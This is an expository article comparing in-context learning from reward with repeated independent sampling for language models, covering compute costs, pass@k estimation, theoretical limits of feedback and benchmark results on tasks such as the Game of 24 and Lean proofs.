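# In-context learning from reward compared with repeated independent sampling

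## The two procedures and how their compute is counted

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text before it. The same question can therefore get a wrong answer on one run and a right one on the next. Anyone who can score the answers can use this variation by collecting many attempts, where an attempt is one complete answer, program or episode. There are two basic ways to collect them.

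In best-of-n sampling, the user runs the model n times independently on the same prompt, scores every attempt and keeps the highest-scoring one. With in-context learning from reward, which papers usually call in-context reinforcement learning, the user adds each attempt and its score to the prompt before asking for the next one. The model is frozen in both cases, meaning that its weights (the numbers learned in training) do not change during the attempts.

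The loop has information that the independent draws lack, but each attempt lengthens the prompt, and the model needs more compute to process the longer prompt at every step. The practical question is which procedure ends up with the better answer given the same compute. A separate question is whether a model whose scores rise over fifty attempts, with its weights fixed, has learned something from the scores or has only searched among answers it could already give. The two questions call for different measurements, and a result that bears on one can easily be mistaken for an answer to the other.

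### One task, both ways

In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), whose prompting method is a simple version of the loop, gives an example prompt for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 that contains three failed attempts. The grader was the language model GPT-4.1 with a separate prompt, and it scored each step from 0 (24 can no longer be reached) to 3 (24 can surely still be reached).

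The first attempt computed (13 − (10 − 4)) × 9 = 63. It scored 3 because only its first step left a solvable position. The second added all four numbers, got 36 and scored 0. The third computed 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, then added the remaining 4 to get 10, when multiplying by 4 would have given 24. It scored 6, with 3 for each of the first two steps.

If these had been independent draws with n = 3, the procedure would stop here and return the third attempt, which is wrong. A fourth draw would start from the puzzle alone and be as likely to succeed as the first. In the loop, the fourth prompt contains the puzzle, the three attempts, their scores and an instruction to do better. The scores are a good reason to keep the first two steps of the third attempt and change the last one, but a model that can't use them gains nothing from the longer prompt.

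Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, supplies the terms for this. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Here the policy is the model itself, written π, and the action is a whole attempt y at a task x. (One can also treat every token as an action, as Song and colleagues do; nothing below depends on it.) The reward r is the grader's score, and the grader may be a test suite, a simulator, a fixed rule or another model. The context is whatever the prompt contains beyond the task. In this notation best-of-n sampling draws every attempt from the same distribution,

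yᵢ ~ π(· | x), for i = 1, …, n,

and keeps the one with the highest reward, while the loop draws attempt t from

yₜ ~ π(· | x, y₁, r₁, …, yₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁).

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes π by updating the weights. In the loop, π stays fixed and only the context it is conditioned on changes. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compare independent sampling with a loop, calling them parallel and sequential sampling. They do not require the feedback to be a score. They also distinguish loops that keep the full history from loops that keep only the last attempt, a choice that greatly affects the compute used.

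The results of independent sampling depend heavily on temperature. The model gives each candidate token a number z, and the probability of drawing that token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Near T = 0, the model draws the token with the highest z every time, so all n draws give the same answer and best-of-n sampling is pointless. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers but more mistakes per draw. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found for one 679-million-parameter model that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single draw and 0.8 for a hundred. A comparison that uses a temperature chosen for single answers therefore puts independent sampling at a disadvantage.

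### Coverage and the pass@k estimator

Suppose the grader returns only pass or fail, and each draw passes with a fixed probability p. All n draws fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes, known as coverage or pass@n, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) plots this curve for p = 0.04. The chance of at least one success is 4% with one draw, about 50% with 17, 87% with 50 and 98% with 100. A model that nearly always fails on a single draw can therefore look quite capable with a hundred draws and a reliable grader.

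Nobody knows p in practice, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Take p = 0.5 and two draws, so that the true coverage is 0.75. An experimenter who makes two draws will see no passes a quarter of the time, one pass half the time and two passes a quarter of the time. The formula, fed with the observed pass rate, then gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by generating n samples, counting the c that pass, and asking how often a random subset of k of them would contain at least one pass:

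pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example this gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75 as they should. Their own experiments used 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

The estimator is valid only for independent draws from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states. Attempts in a loop are not independent, because each one depends on those before it. An experimenter therefore can't estimate a loop's coverage at k = 10 by shuffling the attempts from a single run, and has to run the whole loop several times and count the runs that contain a success. If qₜ is the chance that attempt t succeeds when all earlier ones have failed, the loop's coverage after n attempts is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). With independent draws, every qₜ equals p. Feedback helps when it raises the later qₜ above p, but a context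 full of bad attempts can lower them below p.

The formula also has to be applied to each task separately, because applying it to a benchmark's average success rate overestimates the benefit of more attempts. Chen and colleagues show three problems from HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python exercises, that their Codex model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per draw. With ten draws, the model almost certainly solves the first, and it has an 84% chance of solving the second and a 5% chance of solving the third. Averaging the three probabilities before applying the formula would hide how rarely the model solves the third. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. On the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, success rose from 35.3% with one attempt to 60.5% with four, but it would have reached 82% if every task had had a 35.3%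 chance. On WebVoyager it rose from 78.2% to 94.7%, while the same calculation gives 99.8%. The shortfall comes from tasks that a fresh draw almost never solves, and a loop has the most room to help on those tasks.

### Latest score, mean score and running best

The three Game of 24 attempts scored 3, 0 and 6, so the latest score is 6, the mean is 3 and the running best, the highest score so far, is 6. Suppose the fourth attempt repairs the last step and scores 9, and the fifth tries something new and scores 0. The latest score is then 0, the mean is 3.6 and the running best is 9. Someone who wants the puzzle solved cares only about the running best.

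The latest score and the mean score are useful for checking whether the model's behaviour is changing. Independent draws all come from one distribution, so the expected values of both are the same at attempt 50 as at attempt 1. An upward trend in a loop's latest score, averaged over many runs, is therefore evidence that the context has shifted the policy. The running best can't provide that evidence, because it tends to rise with more draws even when the policy stays the same. If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected best of n independent draws is n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one draw, 0.91 for ten and 0.98 for fifty.

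This is why a comparison with best-of-n sampling has to use the running best on both sides. On a chart of latest scores, the independent draws form a flat line, and a loop that improves even slightly will rise above it, however high the best of fifty draws would have scored. Song and colleagues plot the current attempt in their main charts and the running best in a companion set, and the two aren't interchangeable. The opposite mistake puts the loop at a disadvantage. Gu and colleagues initially compared the last answer from each chain of attempts with the best-scoring answer from the parallel samples. Some chains had found a correct program early and then spoiled it, so letting the chains keep their best answer too narrowed the gap on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, but did not close it.

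The running best also requires a grader that is available when the user needs the answer. As Chen and colleagues note, pass@k is equivalent to picking the best of k samples with an oracle that knows the unit tests used to check the code. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample, and 77.5% with a hundred samples and the tests to choose among them. When the sample was instead chosen by the model's average log-probability, the model solved 44.5%. A noisy grader also hurts the loop, because its errors go into the prompt, so a fair comparison uses the same grader for both procedures and then checks whether the selected answers are actually correct.

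### What counts as the same compute

The simplest way to match the two procedures is to give each the same number of attempts, such as fifty. This generally favours the loop, because an attempt with 49 earlier ones in the prompt counts the same as one made from scratch, even though the longer prompt takes more compute to process. Attempts are still the right unit when grading uses most of the resources, for example when each attempt needs a laboratory test or an overnight simulation. Counting attempts also ignores how much the model writes in each one. Gu and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote much less before answering when the prompt contained earlier solutions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaging under 2,000 tokens in some full-history runs. Fifty attempts in a loop may therefore involve less reasoning than fifty independent ones.

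Counting the tokens that a model writes corrects for length but ignores the tokens it reads. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) used this unit to compare repeated sampling on mathematics problems with seven prompting methods, several of which have a model criticise or choose among its own answers. Mirzaei acknowledges that this unit makes those methods look best. For the method in which a model picks the best of its own eight samples, he could also reconstruct the number of tokens read. This method read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token written, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling. Including the tokens read widened the method's deficit on one benchmark from 14.1 to 16.8 percentage points.

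Mirzaei's way of matching budgets is also worth copying. He measured the compute each method used, plotted accuracy against compute for repeated sampling, and checked whether each other method was above that curve at the compute it used. Equal caps are cruder. *The Sequential Edge* (2025), which reports a win for sequential refinement "at matched compute", caps each of six sequential steps and each of six parallel chains at 4,096 written tokens, or 24,576 per method. A six-step chain that reached the cap every time and kept its whole history in the prompt would also read 61,440 tokens of its own earlier output, which the cap doesn't count. A cap also doesn't show how much compute a method used. Reflexion, for example, retries only after the model judges its answer wrong, and in Mirzaei's runs the smallest model judged every answer right and never retried.

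Counting tokens read and tokens written equally gives too much weight to the tokens read. A model can process the tokens of a prompt together but must write its output one token at a time, so reading takes less time per token. Prices reflect some of that difference, but they also depend on sellers' pricing decisions. Elapsed time is the measure that most favours independent draws, because they can run in parallel.

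### Fifty attempts of a thousand tokens

Let each attempt take 1,000 tokens and ignore the task prompt. Fifty independent draws write 50,000 tokens. Fifty attempts in a loop also write 50,000, but the second attempt reads 1,000 tokens, the third 2,000 and the fiftieth 49,000, which comes to 1,225,000. If reading a token costs a tenth as much as writing one, the reading adds the equivalent of 122,500 written tokens, and the loop costs as much as 172 independent draws. In general a loop of n attempts costs

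n + ρ × n(n − 1)/2

draws, where ρ is the price of reading relative to writing. The second term grows with the square of n. At ρ = 0.1 it overtakes the first after 21 attempts.

A loop can beat 50 independent draws but lose to 172. On a task where a fresh draw succeeds 1% of the time, 50 draws give a coverage of 39.5% and 172 give 82%. A loop that solved the task in 60% of its 50-attempt runs would win if both procedures had the same number of attempts, but clearly lose if they had the same amount of money. To match 172 draws, it would have to raise the success rate of a typical attempt from 1% to about 3.4%.

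At commercial prices in late 2026, ρ is 0.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50. At those rates the loop costs as much as 295 draws. Prompt caching lowers this considerably. The seller stores the processed form of a prompt and charges a reduced rate for that part when the next prompt begins with the same text. This suits a loop that only appends to its history. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal reading price, and the Fable 5.2 page lists each later read at $0.20 per million tokens. In the example, caching each of the first 49 attempts once costs 49 cents in total, and the remaining 1,176,000 tokens of reading cost 24 cents. Writing costs $2, so the loop costs $2.73 with caching, as much as 68 draws at 4 cents each.

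| How the budget counts reading | Cost of the loop in independent draws |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 prices, history cached | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra prices, history cached | 86 |
| A tenth of the price of writing | 172 |
| Either model's prices, no caching | 295 |
| The same as writing | 1,275 |

The caching discount has conditions. If the grader takes longer than five minutes, the loop needs the one-hour cache, which costs twice the reading price to fill and brings the total to about 75 draws. Re-sorting the history by score changes the beginning of the prompt and loses most of the discount. OpenAI also doubles its reading and cache prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens. The fiftieth prompt reaches that length if attempts average about 5,600 tokens.

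Shortening the history also reduces the loop's compute. Reasoning models often discard their long working and keep only the answer. If that leaves 200 tokens of each 1,000-token attempt, the loop uses as much compute as about 75 draws at ρ = 0.1, even without a cache. If the loop keeps only one attempt, either the last or (as program-search systems often do) the best so far, the figure falls to 55. A long task prompt also narrows the difference, because both procedures have to process it on every attempt. With 20,000 tokens of instructions and source code in front of each attempt, the full-history loop uses as much compute as 91 draws instead of 172.

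Anthropic halves its prices for large batches of requests that can wait, which suits independent draws. A loop could get the same discount only by waiting for a batch to finish at each of its fifty steps. Compared with half-price draws, the cached Fable loop is back up to 136. Running draws in parallel also saves time. At 100 tokens per second, fifty simultaneous draws finish in about ten seconds, while the loop needs more than eight minutes plus fifty waits for the grader. *VerilogMonkey* (2025), a study of repeated sampling for hardware-design code, found that when the simulations used for grading ran concurrently, total time grew far more slowly than the number of samples. However, fifty simultaneous draws cost the full amount even if the first one passes, while a loop, or a series of draws made one at a time, can stop at the first success.

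### Winning and learning

An experimenter can tell from the budget and the running best which procedure won, but not how it won. A loop could beat best-of-n sampling without using the reward, because showing a model its earlier attempts with the scores deleted may be enough to stop it from repeating them, and more varied attempts reach a higher best score. The loop could also use the reward only to pick the highest-scoring attempt, then copy it and change a detail. A few lines of ordinary code could direct this kind of local search.

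A loop can also learn from its scores and still reach a lower best score than independent sampling. Suppose the loop's average score climbs from 2 to 6 over fifty attempts, and the climb stops when the experimenter replaces the scores with random numbers. The model was plainly using the scores. But if an independent sample scores 9 one time in forty, the 172 samples that the same money buys will almost certainly include a 9, while the loop may never have produced one.

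## What theory says about when feedback can beat independent draws

### The cost of independent draws

When each independent draw succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p draws on average. When p is small, the chance (1 − p)ⁿ that n draws all fail is close to e^(−np), so 1/p draws contain a success about 63% of the time, and 3/p draws about 95% of the time. For p = 1%, the first success takes 100 draws on average, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300.

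p shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, p is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, and a success takes about 1,250 draws on average. With 40 steps, it takes about 1.6 million. Feedback can help most on long tasks like these.

The 1/p law assumes a grader that can recognise a correct answer. When there isn't one, the usual substitute is majority voting, which returns the most common answer. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods using Δ, the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong answer. Best-of-n with a perfect grader needs at most on the order of 1/Δ draws, while majority voting needs on the order of 1/Δ². Voting needs more draws because the correct answer's expected lead after n draws is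 nΔ, while the random variation in that lead grows as √n, so the lead outgrows the variation only when n reaches the order of 1/Δ².

Suppose the correct answer has probability p = 0.40 and the most likely wrong answer has probability 0.35, so the gap Δ is 0.05. The theorems guarantee a 95% chance of success with about 2,400 votes or 120 graded draws. The figure for graded draws is a worst case, because the proof uses only that p is at least Δ. With p = 0.40, six graded draws are enough. The 1/Δ rate is tight only when p is about as small as Δ and the remaining probability is scattered over many rare wrong answers. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more votes make majority voting less accurate, while best-of-n still takes 1/p draws.

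Many practical graders are somewhere in between, since they give correct answers higher scores on average but make mistakes. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n with such a grader as a contest between two groups. Of n draws, about np are correct and n(1 − p) are incorrect, and the procedure returns a correct answer only if the highest score in the correct group beats the highest score in the incorrect one. If the scores in a group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly

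μ + σ√(2 ln m).

The advantage from a higher mean is fixed, but the second term keeps growing with n, so the group with the wider spread eventually produces the highest score. If that is the correct group, accuracy still approaches 100%, but the failure rate falls only as a power of n. Doubling n then divides the failure rate by a constant, which might take it from 10% to 5%, whereas with a perfect grader it squares the failure rate, taking it from 10% to 1%.

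If the correct answers have the higher mean but the incorrect ones have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The two highest scores draw level at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²],

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. With means one point apart and standard deviations 0.4 apart, n* is about 23. If the standard deviations are 0.3 apart it is about 260, so a small change in the grader greatly changes how many draws are safe. Yano and colleagues applied several reward models (models trained to score answers) to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. Correct answers had the higher mean score, and incorrect answers often had the wider spread. The analysis relies on the draws being independent, so it doesn't carry over directly to a loop, where a wrong answer with a high score also becomes part of the next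 prompt.

### A hidden ten-bit string

A small puzzle shows exactly how much feedback can add. A grader holds a secret string of ten binary digits, and a solver has to submit the whole string. There are 1,024 possible strings, so a uniform random guess is correct with probability p = 1/1,024.

With pass/fail reward and one correct answer among 1,024 candidates, independent guessing takes 1,024 attempts on average. A solver that never repeats a failed guess takes 512.5. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey of how many evaluations such problems require, gives the general figure of (N + 1)/2 for N candidates and a proof that no method does better. Perfect memory therefore saves only about half the attempts, and in a language model it makes each attempt more expensive. If the model kept every failed guess in its prompt, 512 attempts would cost more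 than the 1,024 independent draws they replace: about as much as 1,290 draws at Claude Fable 5.2's cached prices, ignoring the task prompt.

Now suppose the reward is the number of correct bits. The solver guesses at random and scores, say, 6. It flips the first bit, keeps the change if the score rises to 7, and changes the bit back if the score drops to 5. It then does the same with each remaining bit. The first guess and ten flips are enough to submit the secret string, so the solver needs at most 11 attempts, and about 10 on average. Even with the full history in the prompt and no caching, 11 attempts cost about as much as 22 independent draws if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one.

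The method is plain hill climbing, which changes one thing and keeps the change if the score improves. It needs almost no memory. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) proves that a solver can stay within the same limit of n + 1 attempts for n bits while storing only two strings. A solver can therefore beat independent sampling by a factor of a hundred without doing anything most people would call learning.

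The two rewards differ in how much information each attempt provides. Identifying one string among 1,024 takes ten bits. Under pass/fail reward, a failed guess rules out a single string, which provides 0.0014 bits. In the second version, a flip settles one position and rules out half of the remaining strings, which provides one bit. The survey also gives a rough lower limit for any solver. If the grader has k possible scores, each attempt yields at most log₂ k bits, so a search among N candidates needs about log₂ N / log₂ k attempts. For 1,024 strings and the 11 possible scores from 0 to 10, that is about three attempts.

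A finer scale helps only to the extent that the score of one answer reveals something about untried answers. Suppose the grader gave every wrong string a fixed random score below the winning one. Almost every guess would get a different score, but the solver would still need 512.5 attempts on average, because one string's score would reveal nothing about the others. If the ten positions are instead worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 points, each total identifies exactly which positions are correct, and the solver can submit the secret string on its second attempt.

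Independent guesses can collect this information too. According to the survey, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that on the order of n/log n independently drawn random strings, together with their numbers of correct bits, are very likely to determine a secret string of n bits. Best-of-n sampling also draws independently, but it uses the scores only to pick a winner. It therefore wastes information because it ignores most of the scores, not because its draws are independent. In principle, a user could draw a batch in parallel, then show the model all the attempts and their scores before one last attempt.

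Hill climbing also ignores information in the scores that another solver could use. The survey discusses functions that hide the region around the solution. Suppose the grader in the ten-bit puzzle returns 0 for any string with eight or nine correct bits. A hill climber that reaches seven correct bits is stuck, because every single flip lowers its score. But the size of the drop shows whether the flipped bit was correct. Flipping a correct bit leaves six correct and a score of 6, while flipping a wrong bit makes eight correct and gives a score of 0. Trying all ten flips therefore reveals every wrong bit, but only if the solver keeps a record of the attempts that lowered the score. A loop that shows the model only its best attempt so far discards that record.

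The puzzle also overstates the advantage of feedback, because the solver starts with no idea of the answer, while a trained model usually has some idea. Suppose each draw gets each bit right with probability 0.7, independently. Then p is 2.8%, and independent sampling takes 35 draws on average, while hill climbing from a first draw takes 8.7 attempts. With probability 0.9 per bit, p is 35%, and independent sampling takes 2.9 draws, while hill climbing takes 5.1 attempts. The feedback is as informative as before, but hill climbing uses some attempts to test bits that were already right.

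### Feedback that locates the mistake

If the grader in the puzzle reports the position of the first wrong bit, the solver can flip that bit and try again. This takes one initial attempt plus one for each wrong bit, or six attempts on average. Unlike a wrong bit, which has only one alternative, a wrong step in a proof or program may have many.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse the general case, in which the task is to find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps with W options for each step. They measure difficulty by what they call the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the feedback on earlier attempts never determines the reward of the next one. When this dimension is small, a few rounds of feedback are enough to learn most of what there is to know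 about the reward.

| Feedback after each attempt | Order of difficulty | With 10 steps and 10 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | W^L | 10 billion |
| Position of the first wrong step | W × L | 100 |
| That position and the correct step | L | 10 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

Feedback that gives the position of the first mistake replaces one enormous search with L small ones, because the solver can fix the first step before working on the second. Feedback that corrects the mistake makes the small searches unnecessary too. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by the same measure, verbal feedback is never harder to learn from than the reward, as long as the feedback distinguishes between any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

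The reward in this comparison is pass/fail, so these results don't show a general advantage of words over numbers, although they are often summed up that way. A number can give the position of the first mistake just as well as a sentence can, and the 1-2-4-512 scoring rule encodes an entire solution in one number. The advantage of words is that a model can understand "step 3 divides by zero" without knowing the scoring rule, which it would need to interpret a score of 3. The theory takes this understanding for granted, because it assumes that the solver can tell whether a hypothesis about the task is consistent with the feedback it has received.

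It also assumes a solver that explores. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an algorithm called HELiX, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest possible reward under any remaining hypothesis. Regret is the reward lost by not taking the best action, and HELiX's total regret over T attempts grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks, but slowly, since halving the bound takes sixteen times as many attempts. Prompting a language model with its history is more like picking one hypothesis that fits and acting on it, and Xu and colleagues conjecture that this has no such guarantee. In their tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version of HELiX built from prompts generally collected more reward than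 ordinary prompting. However, they compared reward per move, and HELiX calls the model several times for each move.

A language model often has to find its own mistakes. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, study a model that fails, points to the step it thinks went wrong, and tries again with all of this in its context. Each time it flags a step, the step's relative probability in later attempts falls by a constant factor, e^(−η). Under these conditions a correct solution arrives with probability 1 − δ after a number of attempts of the order

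LWm + (LW / pᵣη) log(1/γ) + (1/pᵣ²) log(1/δ),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here m is how often a mistake must recur before the model can recognise it, pᵣ is the chance that it then correctly names the first wrong step, and γ is the lowest probability it gives to the correct next step anywhere along the solution. The important feature is that L appears as a factor and not as an exponent. With 20 steps and 10 equally likely options for each, independent sampling needs 10²⁰ draws on average. If the model always spotted its first mistake and never repeated it, it could fail at most nine times per step, or 180 times in all.

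The gain disappears if the model finds only late mistakes. Once the first step of a proof is wrong, repairing the fifteenth is useless, and that step can go wrong differently after each different beginning. Wolf and colleagues prove that, for a solution with L steps, if the model flags only second-half steps until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, its chance of choosing the right first step does not change for 2^(L/2) attempts, or about a million when L is 40. If the model flags a step some fixed distance after the first mistake, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with that distance. In this theoretical model, raising the probability of a wrong step because it looked promising always lowers the chance of a correct solution, while wrongly flagging a good step a limited number of times only adds some attempts.

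The theorem for early mistakes depends on two conditions that real models sometimes violate. First, γ must be above zero, because feedback cannot produce a step that the model would never write. Second, the model must never resume from a point it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models return to rejected steps, sometimes in loops, and that this accounts for many of their failures.

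### Whether a fixed network can use the scores

The discussion so far has assumed an ideal solver. Huang and colleagues ask whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, could improve from scores while its weights stay fixed. They start with K expert networks, one of which does well on the task. They add a network that runs a bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options by trying them and observing the rewards, and combine all of these networks into one wider transformer. At each attempt, this transformer first outputs a token that names an expert. The token activates that expert's part of the network, which generates the answer. The grader's score is then added to the context and influences the next choice of expert.

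The guarantee bounds simple regret, the gap between the highest possible reward and the expected reward of the latest attempt. At attempt T, simple regret is at most λ + reg(T), where λ is the gap that remains even if the best expert writes every answer, and reg(T) is the bandit algorithm's own simple regret in choosing among experts. With a suitable bandit algorithm, reg(T) goes to zero, so the latest attempts approach the best expert's average quality, whereas independent draws do not improve from one attempt to the next.

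This theorem concerns what a transformer can express. Huang and colleagues choose the weights themselves, and the theorem does not establish that ordinary training produces such a network. The construction also omits some standard transformer components and encodes token positions in a modified way. The weights contain all K experts before the first attempt, and the network's width grows in proportion to K. The network improves by finding the right expert, much as a model in the Bayesian account of in-context learning infers from its prompt which familiar task it faces.

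The experiment with trained networks is very small. Each prompt contained a logic formula and a five-letter string, and the network had to copy the string if the formula could be satisfied and reverse it otherwise. Accuracy levelled off at 63% without feedback, while the larger networks got close to 100% with it. But only two answers were plausible, so learning that one was wrong revealed the right one, and the task required very little exploration.

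The pool of experts also shows how much the type of score matters. Suppose that 20 experts are equally likely to answer, that one of them solves the task 5% of the time, and that the others never do. Independent sampling takes 400 draws on average. With pass/fail reward, a loop can do no better than try the experts in rotation, which takes 390.5. It can't identify the good expert before that expert succeeds, and by then the task is over. If instead the score shows after one attempt that an expert is on the right track, the loop needs on average 10.5 attempts to find the good one and about 19 more to solve the task. (For K experts and a success rate q, rotation takes K/q − (K − 1)/2 attempts, which is always more than half of K/q.)

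### Failed attempts in the prompt

In all of these models a failed attempt is at worst uninformative. In a language model it can do active harm, because text in the prompt makes similar text more likely. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a simple formal version. A task has L steps, and each goes wrong with probability ε₀ in the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ in any attempt that follows a failure. The chance of success within n attempts is then

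1 − [1 − (1 − ε₀)^L] × [1 − (1 − ε₁)^L]^(n−1).

With ten steps, ε₀ = 5% and ε₁ = 10%, at least one of three attempts succeeds 83% of the time when earlier failures stay in the context, compared with 94% when each attempt starts from a clean prompt. Yang found that treating attempts as independent overestimates pass@3 by 17.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Tasks of unequal difficulty produce the same kind of shortfall even when the context does no harm, so experiments that change only the prompt are better evidence of that harm.

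In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated tool calls and program repair. The experiment compared the probability of an action before it failed with its probability once the failure and the error message were in the prompt. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from having the action's text in the prompt. Replacing that text with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the action did not help.

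Larger models are less easily misled by incorrect solutions in the prompt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions along with each problem and told them to check these before answering. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one incorrect solution per problem lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 19% and GPT-5's from 87.5% to 82%. On another competition, GPT-5's accuracy didn't fall. In the Game of 24, the new answers resembled the wrong ones in structure, with similar operations on similar pairs of numbers. Labelling the earlier solution as wrong didn't restore the lost accuracy.

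Useful feedback can therefore improve a retry without making the loop worthwhile. Li and Li (2026) separated these two effects in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, using difficult theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They gave the model Qwen3.6-27B four attempts at each of 167 theorems with different prompts.

| What the prompt added to the theorem | Theorems proved |
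|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt had failed | 33 |
| The instruction, the notice and the failed proof | 18 |
| The instruction, the notice, the failed proof and its error message | 40 |
| The instruction, the notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 |

The error message offset nearly all the harm from the failed proof, but the result was still no better than a fresh attempt. Most of the recovery came from 50 theorems where the failed proof used syntax from an obsolete version of Lean. In those cases the message worked as good feedback does in the theory, because one rejection was evidence against every other proof in the old syntax. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, got no measurable benefit from the error messages.

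Li and Li also ran the loop, which puts failed proofs and error messages in the prompt, for up to 64 attempts on 11 theorems per model. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs with the loop and 62.8% with 64 fresh attempts, although with so few theorems the difference could be chance. For DeepSeek-Prover the figures were 24.5% and 75.3%, a gap too large to be chance. The models read an average of more than 9,000 tokens per attempt in the loop, compared with fewer than 150 per fresh attempt. When each method had 200,000 tokens in total, the loop's success rate was 26 percentage points lower than that of fresh attempts with Qwen and 74 points lower with DeepSeek-Prover.

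Keeping a failed attempt in the prompt doesn't always hurt, even when the only feedback is that it was wrong. *ReAPO* (2026) compares 2,048 independent answers to AIME problems from the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with pairs of attempts, in which the model sees its first attempt and tries again if that attempt fails. Independent answers did slightly better at very small budgets, but at large ones the pairs reached the same coverage with about 1.7 times fewer answers. One rejected answer rules out almost nothing, so the second attempts probably gained by moving away from the model's usual approach, which helps most on problems where that approach hardly ever works. Stopping after two attempts also keeps the prompt short. If reading counts a fifth as much as writing and all attempts are equally long, a pair counts as 2.2 independent draws, and using pairs still reduces the total by a factor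 of about 1.5.

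## Benchmark comparisons with a number as the only feedback

The main evidence that a loop can beat best-of-n sampling with only a number as feedback comes from Song and colleagues (ICLR 2026). Their program runs the loop with the full history and adds a short instruction to each prompt. It labels each score "Reward" and puts it next to the step or answer that received it, without criticism or advice. The history starts empty for each new problem.

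The exploration instruction is to give an answer that differs from all earlier ones, and the exploitation instruction is to use the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. In the preset version of the method, the program alternates between the two. In the autonomous version, the prompt contains both and the model picks one each time.

Besides best-of-n, Song and colleagues tested two methods that put verbal feedback into the prompt. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and revises it. In Reflexion, it writes a reflection after each attempt, in this study with access to the score. They also tested single answers, including a long one in which the model keeps retrying within the same response.

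| Method | Game of 24: problems solved | ScienceWorld: best return out of 100 | Creative writing: how often the loop's text won |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 6% | – | – |
| One long answer | 47% | – | 78.4% |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 | 59.5% |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 | 86.3% |
| Best-of-n | 49% | 75 | 93.8% |
| Loop, autonomous | 84% | 87 | – |
| Loop, preset | 90% | 88 | – |

On the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 wrote and graded 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. A problem counts as solved if SymPy, a program for exact algebra, confirmed that any of the attempts was correct. The figures for best-of-n and the loop therefore both measure coverage with a perfect grader. The loop was at a disadvantage because its prompts contained only GPT-4.1's own scores, which could be wrong.

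It also had an advantage, because the step scores showed where an attempt went wrong, which greatly reduces the search in this puzzle. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients, so there are 36 possible first steps. The second step has 18 possibilities and the third has 6, which makes 3,888 sequences. A solver with reliable step scores could settle one step at a time and would need fewer than 60 attempts. Best-of-n sampling did not use the step scores. A tree search could have used them to abandon a line as soon as a step scored 0, but Song and colleagues did not include one.

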